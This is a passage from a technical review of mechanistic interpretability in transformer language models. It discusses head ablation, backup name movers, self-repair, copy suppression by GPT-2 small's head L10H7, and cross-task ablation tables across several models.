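Richard Wang repeated the head ablations in other models, including GPT-Neo-125M, a model from the research group EleutherAI that is about the same size as GPT-2 small. The last five columns show the share of the induction gain lost to ablation.

| Model | Heads in community / in model | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads, matched by number |
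|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 / 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 / 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 / 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 / 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 / 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(The random sets match the whole community. GPT-2 small's median differs slightly from the earlier table because the draws were new.)

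Ablating the five strongest induction heads raises the loss on the second block only from 0.20 to 0.62 nats in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.24 to 0.59 in GPT-2 Large. Despite this small effect, both models probably copy by induction. In Medium, ablating a larger set of 47 heads stops nearly all copying, while ablating 47 random heads reduces it by only 2%.

The result for GPT-2 Large is harder to interpret. Its community contains a quarter of the model's heads, and ablating it raises loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 120. The share of the gain lost exceeds 100% because the damaged model predicts the second block worse than the first. Ablating random sets of the same size also removes a fifth or more of the gain. The community matters more than random heads, but with this much general damage, the experiment provides little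 evidence about whether the community is specific to copying.

In GPT-Neo, nearly any large ablation stops copying. Removing the community destroys 101.3% of the gain, but removing random heads from the same layers destroys 97.1%. Without that control, the first result would look like excellent evidence for the community. Richard Wang instead treats it as a warning, and links the model's fragility to its residual stream, where a single dimension holds 43% of the variance.

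Large groups can also leave too few heads for a proper control. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so the layer-matched control had to include 222 of the community's own heads. The 90.5% loss from ablating that control therefore doesn't show that unrelated heads matter. Ablating the same number of random heads from outside the community, without matching layers, caused a 2.9% loss.

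### The name movers and their backups

The best-known case of substitution comes from indirect object identification, the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which handles the sentence in three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads, with help from induction heads, mark that "John" has occurred before.
2. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John".
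3. The name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found the three name movers by changing each head's output only along its direct route to the logits, leaving the other heads unchanged. These three had the largest positive effects. But ablating all three at once, using the three-name averages, reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

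After the ablation, eight heads that previously had little direct effect took over, pushing the model towards the right answer. Wang and colleagues named them backup name movers. Four behave much like the original name movers, two attend to both names about equally, and the other two attend more to "John". The choice of these eight is somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers kept only heads whose effect exceeded 2%. The heads that normally lower the correct name's logit also did so less after the ablation, and one of them, L10H7, began to raise it.

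In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads take over from name movers on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers again but froze the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, the ablation would therefore have lowered it by about 0.85 instead of 0.28. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

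Ordinary ablation would show only a weak specificity contrast for the three name movers. If removing them reduced performance by a few per cent on an unrelated task, where no backup heads compensated, they might not seem specific to choosing names at all.

Wang and colleagues therefore judged their circuit by more than its ability to do the task alone. If a model had two identical circuits that could each do the task, either would pass that test, but a full account must include both. They called a circuit complete if removing any subset of its heads has the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. Their circuit passed when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the subsets whose removal produced the largest gap, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 in logit difference, or 87% of the intact model's value, so even this very detailed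 study missed some of the ways in which the model can do the task.

Their test of whether each head belongs in the circuit also allows for other heads substituting for it. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes it matter, rather than removing that head alone. Every head in the circuit then had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

### How the rest of the model makes up for a missing head

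Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this response on ordinary text, one head at a time. They began with a head's direct effect (DE), the amount its output adds straight to the correct token's logit without passing through later layers. If nothing else changed, ablation would lower the logit by exactly this amount. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

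If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If a head has a positive direct effect, negative self-repair means that later parts of the model also contributed less to the logit after the ablation.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" used resample ablation on a million tokens of text and found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For the same head, later layers might restore almost none of the original effect on one token and more than all of it on another.

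Layer normalisation accounts for part of it. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that reflects its overall size. Removing a head often lowers this factor to S′, so everything that remains grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the total change as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term depends on how strongly the model was already predicting the answer. In the invented example below, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on each of two tasks, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02.

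| | Task with a high logit | Task with a low logit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct answer before ablation | 15 | 5 |
| Change from losing the head's direct effect | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Change from rescaling everything else | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Net change | −0.21 | −0.41 |

The head contributes equally to both tasks, but ablating it seems to do about twice as much harm on the second. A 2% change in the normalisation factor is enough to create this difference. A researcher can rule out this effect by repeating the ablation with the normalisation factors frozen at their original values.

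Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough, because the ratio is unreliable on individual tokens and they had to cap it between 0 and 100%. The rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effects, the scaling factor shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. Zeroing one last-layer head could even raise the correct logit on tokens where the head had been increasing it.

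Later attention layers can also compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced an entire attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct effects of all layers before and after. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated an earlier one, such as layer 18, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They found this effect in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for such backups to arise, although Wang and colleagues had guessed that it was their cause.

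Rushing and Nanda also found that late MLP blocks often lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, and lower it less when an ablation has already weakened that token. They call this anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head then lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the MLP block no longer subtracts 0.7. They traced much of this effect to a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied by prompt, so disabling a fixed list of them would not remove the problem.

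Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for circuit studies than it may seem. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even when ablation understates their effects. This defence is weaker for claims of specificity, because a contrast depends on the sizes of two effects. Different amounts of repair on the two tasks can change its sign even when both heads still stand out.

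They also remark, from informal observation, that induction and previous-token heads do not seem to be self-repaired. GPT-2 Medium's small loss from ablating five induction heads could still be consistent with this. Other induction heads may have been copying all along, giving the model more copying heads than it needed, so that no later component had to change its behaviour. Comparing the remaining heads' outputs before and after the ablation would show whether this redundancy or self-repair explains the small loss.

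### Backups and counterweights

More recent work disputes whether backups are really dormant until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they respond to the missing component in the intact model too, and that ablation only reveals this. An ordinary ablation gives one measurement with a component and one without it. The researchers instead varied the component's signal by degrees. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes between the possible answers, and at −1 it favours the opposite answer. They found that a later component's contribution usually followed a straight line:

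E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the later component contributes without the signal, and γ is its response to the signal. Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. In the intact model, the component lowers the correct answer's score by 0.3. When the signal disappears, it raises the score by 0.2. An experimenter would see a backup appear, although the component had followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative γ counterweights.

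The main tests used true-or-false statements in four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between reasonably well. This is evidence against a sudden switch, though other smooth curves might fit about as well. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

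The earlier results fit this account fairly well. Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as dormant, yet they report that those heads contribute 0.57 before any ablation. Rushing and Nanda also saw backup heads moving names in ordinary text while the main name movers were intact. "Backup" describes what these heads do in one set of sentences, and they may have a regular function in other text.

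Layer normalisation also played a smaller role on narrow tasks in the newer studies. It explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation factors on the indirect-object task, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

Removing heads gradually can help to find the limits of self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. With each removal, the backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, the latter had almost stopped suppressing copying, so there was little suppression left to release. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups did not produce the same response, so the backups must also depend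 on other changes in the model.

### Ablating groups and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to ablate groups of heads, but a researcher first has to choose which ones. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and the number rises rapidly for larger groups. Gong and colleagues avoid an exhaustive search by starting from a set S of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating each other head, first with S intact and then with S removed, and look for heads whose effect is larger when S is removed.

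Given the three name movers, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. A control matched for damage used the 16 groups, out of 5,000 random groups of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and change in the model's output. Removing these groups instead gave a score of only 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any damage of that size. Beyond this well-studied circuit, the evidence is weaker. Across 12 further tests, the method's ranking of heads agreed with their measured contribution to repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

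The same idea gives a specificity contrast that allows for substitutes. For a component c and a set S of its possible substitutes, the effect of removing c once S is gone is

E(c, T | S) = E(S ∪ {c}, T) − E(S, T)

and the conditional contrast is

D(c; A, B | S) = E(c, A | S) − E(c, B | S)

In the invented example at the start, head P had a contrast of −0.1 nats. With Q removed first, P's effect on copying is 4 nats. If its effect on the unrelated task stays at 0.1, its contrast becomes 3.9. The first contrast shows what the model loses when only P is removed, and the second shows what P can contribute when it has no substitute. Reporting both would avoid having to call a head that has a backup either irrelevant or essential.

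But a conditional test starts from a model that is already damaged. If removing S has already reduced performance on one task as far as it can go, removing c cannot reduce it further. Removing larger sets also causes more general damage, as happened in GPT-2 Large, so a larger group needs a larger control. Matching the number of heads may not be enough. Gong and colleagues measured how far ablations shifted the model's predictions on unrelated text, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Removing the eight backups along with the name movers gave 0.09, while removing eight random heads instead gave 0.24. The random heads probably did more general damage because some came from early layers. A control like this can make a selected group of late heads look more specific than it is, so a fair comparison would also match the layers or the damage to unrelated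 text.

Redundancy also makes it risky to compare lists of components. Automated methods often build a circuit by deleting connections that seem unnecessary, and where two routes do the same job, a small difference in the data can decide which one survives. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 copying circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same method detected a real difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use separate components for two rules. If a head appears in the circuit for one task but not another, that is therefore weak evidence that it is specific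 to the first.

A successful group ablation also supports a claim only about the group. GPT-2 small's community of 30 heads includes two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and all five induction heads. Ablating it destroys copying and does much less harm to ordinary text, but this does not show that the community serves only copying. Sentences about Mary and John would be a much harder test of that, because the ablation also removes heads that normally supply the answer.

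## One head measured on ordinary text: L10H7 in GPT-2 small

A researcher can measure a component on a large sample of ordinary text instead of picking an off-target task. Such text mixes many tasks in roughly the same proportions as the training data. The most thorough study of this kind is about L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small that researchers first noticed because it seemed to make the right answer less likely.

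### Two narrow tasks, two descriptions

Wang and colleagues found L10H7 in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. In the test they used to find the name movers, replacing the direct output of either L10H7 or L11H10 strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. Both heads attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong.

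In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on a task about facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. L10H7 supplied 33% of the total contribution from heads that favoured the true answer, and L11H10 supplied 37%. Ortu and colleagues noticed that such heads mostly lower the false answer and do little to raise the true one, but from these percentages alone, the two heads could be mistaken for factual-recall heads.

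### Copy suppression, step by step

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had already proposed one explanation for both results. For example, the model might have read "All's fair in love and" and must now predict the next word, "war".

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. L10H7 attends to earlier words that match the current prediction, so at "and" it attends to "love".
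3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love".

Lowering one word's logit raises the probability of every other word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "love" has a logit of 15.0 and "war" has 14.6. If L10H7 subtracts 1 from the logit for "love", then "war" goes from 40% to 65% of their combined probability. According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, GPT-2 small without L10H7 completes the phrase as "love and love".

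The same three steps explain L10H7's effect on the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers predict "Mary", "Mary" is already in the text, and L10H7 lowers the logit for "Mary". Here the copied word is correct, so suppressing it makes the model's prediction worse.

### Evidence from web text and from the weights

McDougall and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They mean-ablated the head's effect on the output and ranked next-token predictions by how much the loss rose. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's benefit, and 80% of a sample from that group met three fixed conditions for copy suppression. The suppressed word had to be among the model's ten most likely predictions before L10H7 acted, the two words the head attended to most, and the ten words whose logits it lowered most. In one example, the correct next word after "Millions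 of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" was "passwords", and L10H7 suppressed the prediction of a third "Adobe".

The researchers also ablated L10H7's direct path to the logits separately from its paths through later components, and found that most of the head's effect on the loss was direct. Up to half of the indirect effect ran through L11H10, which also suppresses copying and does so more when L10H7 does so less. An account of the direct path would therefore cover most of what L10H7 does.

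They then examined the head's weights, which do not depend on any choice of prompts. One set of weights determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token's own logit would be among the ten that fall most. A random token would be among those ten about 0.02% of the time. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance in a text is little reason to predict them again.

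Another set of weights determines where the head attends. When the researchers fed in the vector that stands for predicting a token, the head attended most to that same token in 95.7% of cases. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to represent input tokens and to compute logits, so the head might simply have been matching similar vectors. To test this, they replaced the prediction vector with the model's encoding of an input token, and the match became much weaker. The head evidently responds more to the model's upcoming prediction than to the current input token.

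### What the 76.9% measures

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression. At each position they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that output they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

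effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(direct effect removed)

D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. For example, if removing the head's direct effect gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's direct effect. The measured figure was 76.9%, but it varies a good deal depending on the test.

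| Test on L10H7 | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Restriction on attention only | 95.2% |
| Restriction on output only | 81.1% |
| Both, on the 1% of predictions the head affects most | 88.1% |
| Both, scored by average change in loss | 82% |
| Both, scored by average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token's direction alone | 25% |
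| The same, with related words and a fitted correction for each token | 61% |

The 76.9% measures a reduction in KL divergence, counting only the head's direct effect. It is not how often the head suppresses copying. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so a remaining divergence of 23.1% corresponds to errors about 48% as large as those from removing the head completely. This may partly explain why the absolute change in loss gives a much lower figure. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure to the many predictions on which L10H7 is not very useful. The average change in loss gives a higher figure because errors in opposite directions cancel.

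The right baseline for the 76.9% is the score of other heads, not zero. When the researchers applied these restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many of them kept more than half of their effect. L10H7 scored highest, which supports the hypothesis, but a head that does something else would probably also have reached a good part of the 76.9%.

Some of the remainder is a broader form of the same behaviour. After attending to "prisons", for instance, L10H7 may suppress "prison" most strongly. In 42% of the cases the researchers examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as a plural or a different capitalisation. The restriction on output excludes this suppression of variants. The remainder could also include responses to something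 other than the predicted word, and the 25% in the table shows how much of the head's attention depends on input that the simple account leaves out. *All's Fair in Love and Love* names this as the study's main limitation.

L10H7 could also have unrelated functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have several unrelated roles, based on inspecting the ten learned features most associated with each head. It also warns that a head can appear to have a single role because its less strongly associated features weren't examined. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits heads into separate directions and finds several overlapping functions even in the name movers. If L10H7 does have one main role, it is unusual, and results for it are a poor guide to what the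 same study would find in other heads.

### Its share in self-repair

Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair on indirect objects. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", L10H7 has nothing to suppress, so it stops lowering her logit and the model recovers part of its loss. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y) they ablated name movers, and calculated each head's share of the total change:

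share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

On one task, L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of what the later heads restored, not 39% of the damage. The researchers attribute nearly all of this to copy suppression, because both heads paid the two names almost equal attention once the name movers' signal was gone. The backup name movers do the opposite and attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it.

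### The same operation helps one task and harms another

L10H7 does the same thing in both tasks: it suppresses. Suppression helps on the facts task and gets in the way on indirect objects, so the head's ablation effect is positive on the first and negative on the second. An experimenter who ran an ordinary specificity test and saw these opposite effects might well conclude, wrongly, that L10H7 is specific to recalling facts.

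| Text | Word the model tends to copy | Is it correct? | Suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | "Mary" | Yes | Harms |
| "All's fair in love and" | "love" | No | Helps |
| False statement about the iPhone, repeated | "Google" | No | Helps |
| True statement about the iPhone, repeated | "Apple" | Yes | Harms |

The last row is the most informative, because a head that suppressed only falsehoods would not suppress a true statement. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. They first repeated the original experiment, multiplying the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the stated answer. With that attention set to zero, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 65 of the 10,000 prompts. It gave 412 true answers at the normal level and 5,032 at five times that level. When they changed random heads in the same layers by similar amounts, the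 model mostly repeated the false answer.

Then they replaced the false statement with the true one. The more they strengthened the two heads, the less often the model repeated the truth. At ten times the normal attention, it gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time. Tenfold attention is far outside the heads' normal range, so the size of this drop is weak evidence about ordinary behaviour, but a drop is what we would expect from copy suppression.

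The heads also don't seem to supply the facts. At the tenfold setting, the model gave the true answer to 71% of the original prompts whose subject already contained that answer, such as a product name that includes the maker's name, and to only 23% of the rest.

The effects on names and on facts were both real, but inferring the head's purpose from either one would have been a mistake. McDougall and colleagues reach this conclusion partly from a test on repeated sequences of random tokens. Such sequences contain neither names nor facts, yet L10H7 lowered the prediction of the token that had come next the first time more than any other head in GPT-2 small did.

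L10H7 also shows that ablating a component can affect many tasks without causing general disruption. Ablating this head removes one narrow operation that is useful in many kinds of text, rather than disrupting computation that everything depends on.

### What an average over text can hide

A few off-target tasks can reveal only the functions that the experimenter thought to test. On broad text, a researcher can find where a component matters by sorting the model's predictions by the size of the ablation effect and reading the extremes. This method turned up "Adobe passwords", an example nobody would have designed a task around.

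The average effect is much less informative. If a head lowers the loss by 3 nats on one token in 10,000 and has no effect elsewhere, ablating it raises the average loss by 0.0003 nats. That increase is easy to dismiss, although the head may be essential for that kind of text. Averaging also cancels opposite effects. L10H7 lowers GPT-2 small's loss on average, but it raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it. Two other heads, L8H10 and L9H5, raise the loss on most predictions but still lower it on average.

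Average loss can even improve while a particular ability gets worse. Dahiya and Blondin followed Pythia-160M through training and found that its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. But at step 2,000 it preferred the correct name in only 31.7% of indirect-object prompts, well below chance. It had learned to copy the repeated name, and the head that later suppressed that name had not yet developed.

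That order fits one of McDougall and colleagues' explanations for heads like L10H7, which is that they form to restrain crude copying by earlier layers. In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, replacing the later suppressing head's output did almost nothing at step 1,500, but by the end of training it lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other. However, those heads help with predicting indirect objects, which L10H7 hinders, so they may not be the same kind of head. The explanation also doesn't fit the toy models in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), where a suppressing head develops alongside the copying head and cannot receive that head's output, so it cannot be correcting an earlier prediction.

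Splitting the text into categories reveals some of the variation that an average hides. Campregher and colleagues found that the contributions of L10H7 and L11H10 vary with the type of answer, though both heads favour the true answer throughout. The differences were larger in Pythia-6.9B, where head L24H5 favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. Its average contribution over the whole dataset was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so ranking heads by their average would have missed it.

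## Ablating one task's components and testing the others

Measurements on ordinary text show where a component matters, but not whether one task's components differ from another's. To find out, a researcher can identify the important components for each of several tasks, ablate each set in turn, and test every task each time. The results form a table with a row for each ablated set and a column for each task.

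### How to read a cross-task table

Suppose a researcher has found the components that matter most for copying words, choosing names and continuing lists of months. The invented numbers below are percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Components ablated | Copying | Names | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying set | **40** | 6 | 8 |
| Names set | 5 | **35** | 7 |
| Months set | 9 | 4 | **45** |

The large losses lie on the diagonal, where the tested task is the one the components were chosen for, so each set looks specific. A model in which nothing is specific might give this table instead:

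| Components ablated | Copying | Names | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying set | **40** | 34 | 46 |
| Names set | 38 | **35** | 44 |
| Months set | 41 | 33 | **45** |

The diagonals are identical. A researcher who tested each set only on its own task would get the same three numbers from both models.

It is safest to compare numbers within a column. They all describe the same task with the same starting score, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot distort the comparison. (A strict double dissociation relies on the same kind of comparison.) Li and Subramani summarise each column with a specificity gap:

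gap(A) = E(S_A, A) − average of E(S_B, A) over the other tasks B

S_A is the set of components found for task A. For copying, the gap is 40 − (5 + 9)/2 = 33 points in the first table and 40 − (38 + 41)/2 = 0.5 points in the second.

A task can have a positive gap even if its components aren't specific to it. If the copying set is larger than the others, ablating it will harm every task more, and that alone will give copying a positive gap. The other tasks' gaps will then shrink or turn negative, because they are calculated partly from the harm done by ablating the copying set. If each entry were just the sum of how destructive the ablated set is and how fragile the tested task is, the gaps would average exactly zero. A clearly positive average is therefore better evidence of specificity than any single gap. But if the ablations are so destructive that every task reaches its floor, the gaps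 will be near zero even if the sets do different things.

### Number and month sequences in GPT-2 small

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* compares three tasks in GPT-2 small: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. The researchers measured the logit difference between the next item and the last one given. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over prompts in which the items were out of order. The table shows how much of the intact model's logit difference each ablation removed.

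| Head ablated | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 4.6% | 91.9% | 29.9% |
| L1H5 | 14.3% | 38.0% | 13.2% |
| L4H4 | 13.1% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| L7H11 | 47.2% | 61.5% | 46.6% |
| L9H1 | 8.8% | 29.9% | 44.0% |

The researchers concluded that L0H1 was probably responding to repetition in general. The sequence prompts repeat many words, and Wang and colleagues had already found this head in the circuit for indirect objects, where it detects repeated tokens. Someone who tested only numerals and number words could easily have concluded that L0H1 was specific to number words.

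Part of the contrast comes from differences between the tasks. Number words seem to be the most fragile of the three, because ablating any one of the 12 MLP blocks harmed them more than it harmed numerals or months. The average loss was 42% for number words, 24% for numerals and 29% for months.

Backup components may explain more of the difference between the two tasks. When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuits they had found for these tasks and then also removed L0H1, performance fell by 44% on numerals and 79% on number words. The difference between the tasks shrank from 87 percentage points to 34. The intact model may have other ways to continue numerals that the reduced model lacks.

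The reverse experiment kept one circuit and ablated everything else. Its cross-task table shows how much of the intact model's logit difference remained.

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect objects | −7% | −16% | −9% |

(A negative score means that the model preferred to repeat the last item.)

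The circuits show no clear advantage on their own tasks. The number-word circuit performs better on numerals than the numeral circuit does, and both perform better on months than the months circuit does. This is partly because each circuit was pruned until it retained only about 80% of the performance on its own task.

The last row is the most informative. The indirect-object circuit in this test included all 12 MLP blocks and L0H1, so it had many of the components that any task presumably needs, but it failed at all three sequence tasks. The sequence circuits must therefore share something more specific. L4H4, L7H11 and L9H1 are good candidates, because all three sequence circuits contain them and the indirect-object circuit does not. The table has no column for the indirect-object task, so it doesn't show whether ablating those heads would leave that task unharmed.

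The same researchers tested a wider range of tasks in Llama-2-7B, a newer model with 1,024 heads. They zeroed the 80 to 90 heads in each of its sequence circuits and tested the model on sums it normally got right.

| Heads zeroed | Two-digit additions that failed | Two-digit subtractions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals circuit | 98% | 96% |
| Number-word circuit | 100% | 92% |
| Months circuit | 100% | 94% |
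| 100 random heads | 33% | 20% |

These heads clearly matter more than random ones, and not only for sequences. It is less clear whether they are specific to numerical tasks, because the experiment includes no equivalent test on a task unrelated to numbers or order.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks that look unrelated, indirect object identification and Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did poorly on Colored Objects.

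They looked for important heads by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, but only along a chosen route through the model. The two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads.

The circuits may overlap heavily because the tasks share an algorithm, in this case detecting that a word has occurred before and using that to decide which earlier word to copy. Alternatively, the shared heads may perform a function that nearly every task needs, so they would appear in almost any circuit.

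The overlap alone cannot show whether the tasks share an algorithm or the common heads are general machinery, because both explanations predict high overlap. A cross-task ablation table can distinguish them if it includes tasks that do not need the proposed algorithm. Ablating the common heads should harm only the tasks that use the algorithm if the first explanation is right, but every task if the heads are general machinery.

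Merullo and colleagues offer some evidence for a shared algorithm. They note that in GPT-2 small, the published circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit, so overlap isn't inevitable. Their 78% overlap figure also excludes MLP blocks, which are probably the most widely shared components.

GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours in the question, but it named the right one only 49.6% of the time. Three heads that steer attention away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task were also active in this task, but they attended to all three colours. A fourth head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, was mostly inactive. As further evidence, the researchers intervened by forcing all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours.

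| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The head that lowers logits | 78.1% |
| The three heads that steer attention | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Redirecting the three steering heads made the heads that copy a word to the output attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is better evidence than the rise in accuracy, because the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong to redirect the heads. The steering and copying heads therefore seem to interact in the same way in both tasks. The intervention does not show how much performance on an unrelated task would fall without them.

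### Six tasks in five newer models

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of overlap did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs, and they designed their experiments to do so. They studied five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions.

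For each model and task, they followed the same steps:

1. For each of 1,000 prompts, estimate how much every head and MLP block matters to the answer, and keep the top 10%.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that make the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.
3. Zero that circuit and measure accuracy on 200 held-out prompts from each of the six tasks.
4. As a control, zero randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, matched to it in number and type.

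They then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks. They also used two methods to estimate importance, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in a component's output between two prompts by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that output, but they estimate the sensitivity differently.

| Circuit made of | Method | Accuracy lost beyond the control's loss | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
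|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 11% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 50% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

(The third column is a share of the intact model's accuracy on the circuit's own task.)

The first row resembles Huang's result for copying heads in GPT-2 small. Ablating the circuits does far more harm than ablating random components, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much harm as ablating the task's own. In the second row, ablating the circuits does barely more harm than the control. The gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps are above 13. In the other three models, the gap is between −1.0 and 1.1.

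Mean ablation gave slightly larger gaps on average. For both methods, accuracy losses from ablating whole-component circuits correlated at 0.97 between zero and mean ablation.

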